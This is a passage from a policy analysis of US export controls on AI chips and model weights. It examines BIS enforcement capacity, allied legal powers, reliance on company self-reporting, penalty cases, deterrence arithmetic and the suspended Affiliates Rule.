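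An embargo that would ruin the developer might do little harm to the bank in Mumbai once the bank has the weights. The developer needed 30,000 chips to train the model, but a one-terabyte model fits into the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can hold it. The bank could find two servers second-hand or use chips from another manufacturer. BIS could order the bank to delete the file but would have no reliable way of knowing whether it had kept a copy.

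The United States would still have some influence. Two servers can handle only a limited number of users, so a company offering the model to millions of people would need many more chips. A stolen or diverted model also loses value as better ones appear, and a bank that wants the next version has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. These considerations would do little to deter someone who wanted the model for a single cyberattack.

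BIS could punish the French developer more easily, because it needs a new generation of chips for its next model. This suggests that a control on weights has to deter developers from sending the file, because BIS can't easily punish the company that receives it.

### What allies can do under their own law

If France required its own licence to export weights, many of these difficulties would disappear. French officials could demand the logs, question employees and bring a case in a French court. Controls imposed by allies would therefore improve enforcement more than another extension of US jurisdiction would.

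CSIS examined whether allies had the legal powers to impose their own export controls as of early 2025. Most could add items to their national control lists without waiting for an international agreement. The European Union cannot require its members to control semiconductor technology, but Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets each member control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used Article 9 in June 2023 to require licences for advanced chip-making equipment. Japan also required licences for 23 types of equipment that year, under a 1949 foreign exchange and trade law.

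Allies had fewer powers over particular users and uses:

- No ally had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a Dutch control applied to goods leaving the Netherlands and not to goods made elsewhere with Dutch machines.
- The EU and its members had no counterpart to the Entity List and had to use sanctions law against individual companies. Japan's list covered only companies linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
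- Allied controls on end use were mostly limited to the same weapons and military purposes. Training a commercial AI model would not normally qualify.

International agreement is slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate dual-use controls, usually adds items only once a year and needs the consent of every member, including Russia. CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

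National controls are quicker, but they would leave gaps within the EU because most dual-use items can move freely between member states. A French company could send weights to a server in another member state and export them from there, unless that country had adopted a similar control.

The Dutch and Japanese licensing rules are the clearest cases of allies using their powers, but both cover machines that weigh many tonnes and come from a few manufacturers. They provide little evidence about whether either government could control the transfer of a file. CSIS treats legal authority, enforcement capacity and willingness to act as separate problems, and a government may have the authority without the capacity or the willingness. Prosecutors abroad also tend to use the laws they already have. Singapore's 2025 case over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips, for example, was for fraud.

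### Objections and counter-measures

A long-standing objection to extraterritorial rules is that they override the decisions of other governments. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline by extending US export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American manufacturer, to deliver its compressors anyway. Washington had leverage over the subsidiary and barred it from receiving American goods. But US allies protested, and Washington lifted the pipeline restrictions that November because the dispute with them had become too damaging.

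A second objection is that the foreign direct product rule works only while foreign factories depend on US technology, and every extension gives them another reason to look for alternatives. How much this matters depends on how easy alternatives are to find. They are still hard to find for the most advanced chips, so any effect on the rule may take years to appear.

Supporters reply that a purely domestic rule would hurt American companies and achieve little else. CSIS reports that before the October 2022 controls, Chinese companies had obtained restricted American chip-making equipment and spare parts through partners based abroad. If a Chinese buyer can get the same item from a company in another country, American suppliers lose the sale and China still gets the technology. This argument is strong for chips but weaker for weights, because extending the rule to foreign companies does not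 make their transfers easier to detect.

European law offers companies only limited protection. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws and lets them sue for their losses. But it applies only to the laws listed in its annex. The EU last updated that list in 2018, in response to American sanctions on Iran, and it then covered measures on Cuba and Iran but not the chip controls. Since December 2023 the EU has also been able to respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market, under its Anti-Coercion Instrument.

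CSIS counts at least five Chinese economic security laws since 2020, and finds that China, unlike America's allies, can apply its export controls outside its territory and against particular countries. Rules from January 2021 let China's commerce ministry order people and companies in China not to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. A company may then have to choose which country's law to break, because under the EAR, obeying foreign law does not excuse anyone from obeying American law.

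Chinese officials have also put pressure on America's partners. As the Netherlands moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador there warned that "China won't just swallow this".

In late 2026, several of China's measures against the United States were suspended as part of a trade truce:

- According to 王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, the commerce ministry extended its suspension of a near-total ban on exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. The suspension runs to 27 January 2027. It also covers stricter checks on graphite.
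- Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a further two-month suspension, from 10 November, of measures that had barred 11 American entities from trade with China and new investment there.
- Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports the same extension for a ban on sending dual-use items to 16 others. Exporters can apply for licences in the meantime.

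The two-month suspensions cover almost the same period as the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Neither government has repealed its restrictions, and both can bring them back in January 2027. A distributor half-owned by a listed Chinese company can buy many American goods without a licence this December but may need one for the same order six weeks later.

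## How much does enforcement depend on companies reporting on themselves?

In most of the system, companies decide whether the rules apply to a sale, gather the facts about the customer, keep the evidence and choose whether to report a breach. Officials look at a fraction of the results. For example, if the suspended Affiliates Rule comes back into force, sellers will have to find out who owns their distributors, because BIS will not tell them which ones the rule covers.

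### One sale, from order to audit

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 64 servers from a server maker in California. The servers contain 512 Nvidia H100s in total, or about 8.1 million TPP. The sale needs a licence, so officials will review it before it goes ahead, but most of what they know about it will come from the two companies.

The seller first classifies the servers. This is easy for an H100, because its specifications are public, but harder for a new or modified product. A company that is unsure can ask BIS to classify the product. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, BIS processed 3,700 such requests in fiscal year 2023, down from 5,577 in 2013.

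The seller then screens the customer, usually with software that compares names in the order with the government's lists. This works only if someone has entered the names correctly. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) describes a failure at GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker. Between February 2021 and October 2022, the company sent 74 shipments of silicon wafers, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. The wafers were for another Chinese company, and someone had entered that customer's name in the "ship to" field instead of SJ's. The screening missed SJ's name, although it was in the address field every time. When SJ was entered correctly for a second customer's orders, the same system blocked the shipments until BIS licensed them.

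Next, the Malaysian company signs a statement about who will use the servers and for what. BIS relied heavily on such promises when it opened a route for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026. According to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, applicants must certify, among other things, that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. They must also identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could check the shipment limit against the manufacturer's sales records. Tang and Tran doubt that it can verify the other promises, because owners can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

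Officials at BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State then review the application. An executive order gives them 90 days, not counting certain delays, to settle it or refer it to the President. They can use intelligence and earlier inspections as well as the applicant's paperwork, but GAO found that this information was scattered. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department officials said they did not always know a report existed.

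When the servers leave the country, the seller files an electronic export declaration. In the GlobalFoundries case, BIS found that the company had submitted inaccurate data for all 74 shipments, so the government's trade records contained the company's errors.

Both companies must then keep their records for five years, and the licence may require further reports. Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five of the licences and said that in three cases the conditions only repeated assurances the exporter had already given.

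BIS may also conduct an end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer, confirms that it is a genuine business and asks what has happened to the goods. In fiscal year 2023, BIS made 1,509 of these checks and processed 37,943 licence applications. Even if every check had concerned a different application, BIS would have checked only about 4% of applications.

Suppose the seller's own auditors discover that it sent 100 of the chips to a company the licence did not name. The regulations generally let the seller decide whether to tell BIS. If it stays silent, BIS may learn of the breach only through an informant, another investigation or a lucky inspection.

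### Why BIS leaves so much to companies

The seller already has the order, the emails and the technical drawings, while BIS would have to collect them at public expense, some from abroad.

BIS also prefers cooperation as a matter of policy. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), BIS officials told investigators that companies respond faster to a request than to a new regulation, and that it is hard to write one rule that suits both manufacturers and distributors.

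Inspections are expensive, though perhaps less so than expected. BIS sends pairs of agents to countries that its permanent officers don't cover, and each pair can make 25 to 30 quick checks in a week. At that rate, about 70 agents, each working abroad for 40 weeks a year, could make one visit for every licence application in 2023. But that estimate leaves out the many controlled goods that travel under licence exceptions, and a visit shows only where goods are on that day.

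BIS has more money and staff than it did in 2024, and has asked Congress for far more:

| | 2024 or 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS funding | $191 million (2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Funding for enforcement | $87 million (2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (2024) | 25 | 65 |

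BIS head Kessler told Congress in July that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The FY 2027 budget request includes 290 more agents, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (*BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). A House spending bill would provide the full $450 million requested (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*).

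The President's budget for 2026 proposed a 123 per cent increase in funding for BIS's enforcement unit, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* by Peters (2026), who heads the unit. But the unit's funding rose by about 40 per cent.

Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticises the 2027 request for favouring agents over licensing, outreach and guidance. The criticism is reasonable because companies classify their own products, and honest ones need somewhere to take hard questions. The request includes 38 more engineers and technical experts, but Kessler described their job as supporting enforcement cases.

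### What congressional reviewers found

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff spent 15 months reviewing thousands of pages from BIS and four American chipmakers: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Investigators had repeatedly found these companies' chips in Russian weapons, despite the export controls.

BIS publishes a guide to running a compliance programme but does not require companies to follow it, and none of the four companies followed it fully. BIS reviews a company's programme only if the company asks, and the company can ignore its advice. It had not reviewed any of the four companies' programmes since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Among all semiconductor-related companies, it reviewed the programmes of only four from October 2021 to May 2024.

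The subcommittee also asked how BIS used the broad legal definition of "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly probable. That part of the definition is the best suited to companies that avoid asking questions, but as of 2024, BIS said it had never brought a case for a knowing violation on that basis.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 1,304 end-use checks abroad related to Russian diversion, but only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. The four companies' combined exports to those two countries nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. In 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level.

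In about a quarter of all end-use checks, officials either find a violation or false information, or cannot confirm what happened to the goods. The rate for trade as a whole is probably lower, because BIS tends to check buyers it already has some reason to doubt.

Self-reporting also depends on whether officials can use what companies send them. BIS built its main computer systems in 2006. When the subcommittee's staff watched a demonstration in August 2024, they found that a search for a company name ending in "Inc." could miss the same company listed as "Incorporated". Analysts ran overlapping searches, copied the results into spreadsheets and compared them by hand.

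The investigation is limited evidence about AI chips. The staff chose these four companies because their products had reached Russia, so they may not be typical. Many of the chips in Russian weapons are cheap components that distributors sell in huge numbers, whereas an AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and has fewer potential buyers. The investigation was also the work of one party's staff, but its findings about BIS come largely from the agency's own letters, briefings and computer systems.

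Dependence on companies can affect the regulator's behaviour. BIS told the subcommittee that requests for certain records might discourage the four companies from cooperating voluntarily. The subcommittee objected that BIS was in effect asking Congress to scrutinise the companies less, and recommended compulsory standards for compliance programmes and regular outside reviews, which American law already requires of money-transfer businesses to prevent money laundering.

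GAO's review, which ran from February 2024 to June 2025, focused on BIS's staffing. BIS's funding grew 52 per cent after inflation between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but 104 of its 182 additional positions went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. The licensing unit had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while applications rose 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023.

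BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. Its workload figures counted applications and inspections but not the time each one took, and it did not give GAO the model behind its staffing estimates. Without that information, Congress cannot easily tell how many inspections 370 more enforcement positions would produce. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

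### The discount for disclosure

BIS offers lower penalties to companies that report their own breaches before the government learns of them in some other way. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies of Critical Importance* explains that in September 2024 BIS put into its regulations several policies it had introduced by memo since 2022. One aim was to simplify the disclosure of minor breaches, NYU Compliance & Enforcement notes. BIS also added that if a company finds a significant breach and chooses not to report it, it will count that decision against the company, Compliance Week reports.

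BIS's guidelines set a base penalty, which officials then adjust for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme:

| Type of case | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

The legal maximum penalty per violation is twice the transaction value for large sales and a fixed sum, now about $374,000, for small ones. For an ordinary breach involving a $10 million sale, the base penalty is up to $5 million if the company reports itself and up to $10 million if it doesn't. For an egregious breach, it is up to $10 million with self-reporting and up to $20 million without.

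A company that cares only about fines will disclose if:

fine after disclosure < chance of being caught × fine if caught

Under the guidelines, disclosing a violation halves the maximum fine, so disclosure lowers a company's expected fine only if its chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year, so few companies would expect the chance to be that high. In practice, BIS offers some companies a much larger reduction. GlobalFoundries paid $500,000, or about 3 per cent of the value of its shipments. TechPowerUp's *GlobalFoundries Faces $500,000 Sanction Fine* (2024) quotes the BIS enforcement director, John Sonderman, who called such reductions "the main incentive" of the disclosure policy.

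Companies will keep quiet if the discount for disclosing a breach is too small, but too large a discount lets a careless company break the rules, confess and pay little, which gives it less reason to prevent the next breach. BIS can still fine a company that comes forward, as it did when it imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte, which builds semiconductor factories. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may deal with breaches internally if the government penalises disclosing companies more aggressively.

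The Justice Department has given companies more reason to disclose their own criminal violations. Under a policy of March 2026, it will normally decline to prosecute a company that does so and meets the policy's conditions, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. Previously, such a company could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, which is less favourable.

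### A company that disclosed and one that did not

Supporters of self-reporting can argue that it suits an industry where a few large companies make most of the important products. These companies have compliance departments, assets in the United States and a lot to lose.

GlobalFoundries fits this argument well. It expected $1.5 billion in federal subsidies, so it had good reason to stay on good terms with the government. In April and November 2023, it reported its shipments to SJ. The maximum penalty, counting each shipment as a separate violation, was about $48.5 million, roughly a hundred times what the company paid. BIS might never have found the breach without the company's help, because the order records and the export filings were both wrong. But the shipments had gone on for 20 months, and the company first reported them more than five months after the last one.

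Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-making equipment, is also large and exposed to American penalties. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) reports that after the Chinese chipmaker SMIC went onto the Entity List in December 2020, Applied sent it ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, without a licence. Applied partly built the machines in the United States, then shipped them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing before they went to SMIC. Applied believed the work in Korea turned them into foreign products that might fall outside the regulations. BIS disagreed, because production had begun in the United States and few if any parts had come to Korea from elsewhere.

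In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million, the legal maximum, in a case that *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) lists as having no voluntary disclosure. BIS counted 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million. Federal prosecutors issued a subpoena in August 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government extends investigation into Applied Materials for alleged China sanction breach*. Applied Materials (2026) blames a "misunderstanding" of whether the regulations applied, but BIS saw evidence of evasion and had sent the company an is-informed letter in 2020.

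The breach began when Applied judged for itself whether the machines were subject to the EAR. It decided that they might not be, so it saw no reason to apply for a licence, and officials had no application to review. A company that believes it has complied also sees nothing to disclose. Applied's size and American assets made it easy to penalise, but they did not reveal the breach.

GlobalFoundries paid a penalty worth 3 per cent of the value of its shipments, and Applied paid one worth 200 per cent. Disclosure explains only part of the gap, because GlobalFoundries had made a data-entry error, while BIS accused Applied of evasion. Cases like these also don't show how often companies find a breach and keep it secret.

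Peters argues that even the maximum fine is too low. Suppose a seller makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales and would have to pay two dollars if caught. It still profits on average if its chance of having to pay is below one in four. A company can face consequences beyond the fine, however. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) notes that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company. Applied must also carry out internal audits and certify the results to BIS. If it fails to do so, or does not pay, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its exports.

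BIS relies on Applied to check itself even after imposing the maximum fine. The threat of an export ban gives Applied a strong reason to do this properly, because it plans to go on selling machines abroad, but a reseller set up for a single deal has no such reason.

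## Why does enforcement weaken as more firms are covered?

An export control agency can inspect only a limited number of companies a year. If its staff doesn't grow as fast as the number of companies a rule covers, each company becomes less likely to be inspected. Covering more companies also tends to bring in ones that are harder to punish, and it spreads the evidence among more people.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

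The comparison of gain with expected penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Say that inspectors make K checks a year, spread at random over N companies, and that a check on a company that has broken the rules finds the breach with probability d. If the government can prove every breach it finds and collect the penalty, a company complies when:

gain from the breach < (K × d / N) × penalty

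The table uses invented numbers: 200 checks a year, a one-in-two chance that a check finds a breach, and a penalty of $300 million.

| Companies covered | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 per cent | $30 million |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | $3 million |

A breach worth $10 million would lose a firm money on average in the first row and make it money in the second, even though the fine and the number of inspectors are the same.

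BIS would need 2,000 checks a year to bring the expected penalty back to $30 million. Better inspections would help less. Because d cannot exceed one, even perfect checks would only raise the expected penalty from $3 million to $6 million. BIS's 2027 budget request would slightly more than double its enforcement positions, which might offset a doubling of N but not a tenfold rise. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids BIS to charge for licence applications, so covering more companies does not raise money for checks.

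Raising the fine, a cheaper answer in Becker's model, is limited by the legal maximum of twice the value of a large sale. A fine of that size deters only sellers who make less than 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales when the rule covers 1,000 companies, and less than 2 cents when it covers 10,000. Anyone smuggling banned chips would expect to make far more than 2 cents.

The number of cases an agency reports can rise even as enforcement weakens. Suppose 5 per cent of the 1,000 companies break the rules, and a check on an offender detects the violation half the time. Then 200 random checks will find about five of the 50 offenders. If the rules expand to cover 10,000 companies and 20 per cent break them, the same number of checks will find about 20 of the 2,000 offenders. The agency can report four times as many cases, although an offender's chance of being caught has fallen from 10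 per cent to 1 per cent.

### What self-reporting can add

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds voluntary disclosure to this kind of model and shows two advantages. The authority saves money because it does not need to detect people who report themselves, and offenders bear less risk because they trade an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

In the example, when the rule covers 1,000 companies, a company that cares only about money will confess to a breach if the fine for confessing is below $30 million. That threshold falls to $3 million when the rule covers 10,000 companies. BIS's standard discount of half would set the fine at $150 million, which is too high in both cases.

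The agency could lower the fine for companies that disclose a breach to just under $3 million, and they would then report themselves. This would save the agency work, but it would not restore the lost deterrence, because any breach that earned more than the fine would still be profitable.

Confessions also save few inspections. If 500 of the 10,000 companies confess, inspectors can concentrate on the other 9,500, whose chance of being caught rises from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. Confessions help more when they name other people. A seller's confession may lead investigators to the broker and the buyer, and a seller who suspects that the broker will confess first has a stronger reason to come forward.

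Real companies also dislike risk. If a $300 million fine would bankrupt a firm, the firm might pay well over the expected loss of $3 million to eliminate a 1 per cent chance of being fined.

### Later firms have less to lose

The formula treats all N companies alike, but a rule based on computing power covers the largest companies first. As chips get cheaper and training runs get bigger, smaller companies also cross the rule's threshold.

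A small company may be unable to pay a large penalty. If it has only $5 million within reach of an American court, a $300 million penalty can cost it no more than $5 million. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent, the expected penalty is $50,000.

Newly covered firms are also more likely to break the rules without knowing it. A company with no export lawyer may not realise that its model or data centre is covered, and penalties can't deter a breach it doesn't know about. It needs guidance from officials, who may be the same ones reviewing licences.

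There is little direct evidence on how well small or new AI companies comply with export controls. GlobalFoundries and Applied Materials broke the rules despite being large and experienced. Computing power is expensive enough to keep out the smallest operators. A data centre at the November 2026 threshold, equivalent to about 758 H100s, would contain about $23 million worth of chips at $30,000 each. The argument about small firms applies more to resellers, who may hold the chips for only a few days.

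### A total that no seller can see

Some limits apply to the total of many transactions. The AI Diffusion Rule limited each buyer's small orders to 26,900,000 TPP a year across all sellers, and BIS did not limit the number of sellers.

Consider a Chilean company that orders 600 H100s from each of four sellers, to arrive in batches of 200:

| | TPP | Share of the annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 200 | 3.17 million | 12 per cent |
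| One seller's three batches | 9.5 million | 35 per cent |
| All four sellers' batches | 38 million | 141 per cent |

Each seller receives an order for about a third of the limit, in batches just below the 3,200,000 TPP at which it would have had to notify BIS in advance. The ninth batch to arrive takes the buyer over the limit, and whoever ships it has exported without authorisation, although its own records show no problem.

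The buyer would not have had to lie to the sellers. The certificate it signed for each of them stated that it had not *received* 26,900,000 TPP that year, so all four would have been true if it signed them in January, before the first delivery. The buyer would have broken its duty to email BIS on reaching the limit, but BIS would have had to discover that itself.

BIS would have received copies of the four certificates within 30 days of the exports. The certificates would have shown that one company was buying from four sellers, but not how much it was buying, because the form asked for a general description of the goods and their control-list codes, not quantities. Officials could have found the quantities in export declarations for servers shipped from the United States, but a server sent directly from Taiwan to Chile does not need an American export declaration.

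Buyers can evade a limit by splitting their orders among several sellers, which is impossible with only one seller and gets easier as sellers multiply. A shared record of sales would prevent much of this. Many American states have one for pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine. Pharmacies enter each sale in a common database, which blocks purchases above the legal limit. Some buyers got around it by sending other people to buy for them, and a chip buyer could do the same with shell companies.

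### Too many reports

Wider coverage produces more reports, but officials may find fewer cases of diversion in them. In another invented example, a rule covers 1,000 companies, which file 2,000 reports a year, and 20 of those reports contain signs of real diversion. A screening program flags 90 per cent of those 20 and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The staff have just enough time to investigate all 216 flagged reports, and they find 18 cases of diversion.

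The rule then expands to 10,000 companies, which file 20,000 reports. Most of the new companies are harmless, so only 40 reports contain signs of diversion. The program now flags 2,032 reports, including 36 of those 40. The staff can still investigate only 216, and if they choose at random they will find about four of the 36. They find less than a quarter as much diversion as before, even though there is twice as much to find.

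Companies that can be punished for failing to report something suspicious may also report doubtful cases to protect themselves, which makes the ratio worse.

Reports are still the only way to calculate a total like the Chilean buyer's, so simply asking for fewer of them would not solve the problem. Their form also matters. A computer can add up quantities entered in a standard database, but for small orders BIS told sellers to email the certificates with "LPP Shipment" in the subject line.

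### How fast the numbers could grow

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed various thresholds. In their central case, they assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

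| | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 operations | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 operations | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The lower threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act. If the number of checks stayed the same from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, checks per model above 10^26 would fall by about 70 per cent.

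Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar central forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central forecast rises to 235 by 2030. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When Kumar and Manning used their method to reconstruct the counts for 2020 to 2023, every actual figure fell within their 90 per cent interval, but some were near the edge.

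These numbers could be too low as a guide to export controls. The database leaves out many less prominent models. Epoch AI also counts a model and its further-trained versions as one, as it does with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but the US control on weights covered modified versions too.

They could also be much too high. The US threshold rose with the best published model, so if open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, most closed models would drop out of the control within a few months of release. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, counting only models within a factor of ten of it. It captured a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A moving threshold keeps the workload steady, but it releases older models from control even if they are just as dangerous as before.

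In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, all made by just 12 developers. Inspectors could visit 12 companies several times a year, so what matters most for controls on weights is growth in the number of companies that receive and store the files, and for controls on chips, growth in the number of buyers and resellers.

It is hard to tell even which developers are covered. Epoch AI had high-precision estimates of training compute for only nine of the 33 models. It found another 22 models that were probably below 10^25 operations but couldn't rule them out. Its estimates of training compute from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It judged that Anthropic had probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so an outsider could not have told whether the model was above the American threshold.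 An agency with the power to demand training logs could find out, but it would first have to decide which developers to ask.

### The 50 per cent rule

The Affiliates Rule shows how a short change in wording can bring many more companies under export controls. Before BIS issued the rule in September 2025, a seller could generally comply with the Entity List by comparing its customers' names with the published list. The rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury Department's long-standing 50% Rule for economic sanctions, and that it also covered companies at least half-owned by those on BIS's list of military end users.

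BIS (2025) explains that the restrictions passed down through chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of company B, B owned half of C, and C owned half of D, the rule covered all of them, although the listed company's indirect stake in D was only 12.5 per cent. If every company held a majority stake in each of five others, one listing would cover five companies at the first level, 30 by the second and 155 by the third.

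BIS had a good reason to make the rule automatic, because it then covers a new subsidiary even before officials discover it. But sellers must trace each buyer's owners, perhaps through company registers in several countries, and a company can still escape the rule by selling shares until its listed owners hold 49 per cent.

BIS's estimates of the burden include only a small part of the work of checking customers' ownership. Thomson Reuters reports that BIS expected a one-year suspension of the rule to reduce licence applications by about 245, less than 1 per cent of the number it processed in 2023. At BIS's estimate of 29.7 minutes per application, that would save about 121 hours nationwide. But to find the sales that need those applications, sellers would have to check the ownership of many other customers. If 10,000 exporters each spent ten hours on this, the total would be 100,000 hours.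 Many might instead stop selling to customers whose ownership was unclear, and the estimate would not include those lost sales either.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. On 9 October 2025, China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, which many electronics and car manufacturers need. Presidents Trump and Xi then held trade talks in South Korea. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that China agreed to suspend its restrictions, and BIS then suspended the rule. The suspension covered all countries, not just China.

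Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically in November 2026 unless BIS acted, and advised companies to use the year to fill gaps in their knowledge of who owns their customers. Four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in its notice and said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce.

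Six weeks is too short to show whether sellers could have complied with the rule. The suspension doesn't show that the rule was unworkable either, because the government gave it up in a trade negotiation. But the repeated short deadlines affect compliance, because a distributor deciding in December whether to pay for ownership research doesn't know whether it will need that research in February.

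### Ways to break the link

The formula assumes that inspectors choose companies at random, but a sensible agency would check high-risk companies more often. Suppose BIS can identify 500 of the 10,000 companies as high-risk, perhaps because they are new, have no website and order far more chips than they could house. If it spends 150 of its 200 checks on them, each one's chance of being caught rises to 15 per cent and its expected penalty to $45 million. For each of the other 9,500, the expected penalty falls to about $0.8 million.

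This works as long as the serious offenders are in the high-risk group and can't easily leave it. A smuggler who learns what makes a company look suspicious can avoid scrutiny by buying an old company with a website. The agency also has to notice where the risk has moved. BIS made only five checks in Armenia in the two years when American chipmakers' exports there were rising sharply.

The formula also assumes that only official inspectors find breaches. Computers, auditors and employees find them too, and their number can grow along with the number of companies. If they give each offender an extra chance r of being caught, then for small chances:

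chance of being caught ≈ r + K × d / N

However large N becomes, the chance never falls below r. With r at 5 per cent, and the other numbers as before:

| Companies covered | Expected penalty, inspections only | Expected penalty with r = 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30 million | $45 million |
| 10,000 | $3 million | $18 million |
| 100,000 | $0.3 million | $15.3 million |

Automated screening is the cheapest way to raise r, because once a seller has the software, checking another name costs almost nothing. Companies that already trace their customers' owners to comply with the Treasury's sanctions rule could use the same data for the Affiliates Rule, so complying with it may cost less than its critics fear. But software can only check what someone has entered, as GlobalFoundries discovered, and it won't find an owner who isn't listed in any register.

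Outside auditors can see more, including stockrooms and internal emails. Because the companies pay for them, coverage can expand without a larger government budget. But being paid by the companies also gives auditors a reason not to upset them, so the agency has to inspect some of the audits and be willing to disqualify auditors.

Employees often know about a breach long before outsiders do. Angelucci and Han, in a study of corporate crime, observe that reporting schemes usually offer companies lower penalties and often protect the employees involved, but that schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. The Justice Department's policy on voluntary disclosure rewards the company. A scheme that paid an employee a share of the fine would make it riskier for managers to conceal a breach, although investigators would have to separate reliable tips from those motivated by grudges.

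All these methods work best in established companies, which have software, auditors and staff who might object. A shell company with one director has none of these, but it must buy its chips from someone, so its supplier is the most useful source for detecting violations.

If 10,000 buyers get their chips through 20 large manufacturers and distributors, an agency that can make 200 checks a year can visit each supplier ten times. The suppliers then check the buyers. Unlike the agency, a supplier earns more as it gains customers, so it can afford more compliance staff.

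BIS already uses gatekeepers in chip production. When a factory makes an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, the rules presume the chip is controlled unless the factory shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways factories and packaging companies can rebut that presumption. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so applying it to them can cover any number of designers. The AI Diffusion Rule gave cloud providers a similar role, and BIS warned that they could be treated as aiding and abetting a violation if a customer exported covered weights without a licence.

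A gatekeeper loses money on every sale it refuses, so it will check buyers closely only if it fears the penalty for not doing so. It also knows much more about its own customers than about the buyers they resell to. A manufacturer may check a distributor thoroughly and still have no record of where the chips go after the distributor sells them.

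## What do the chip controls show about enforcement abroad?

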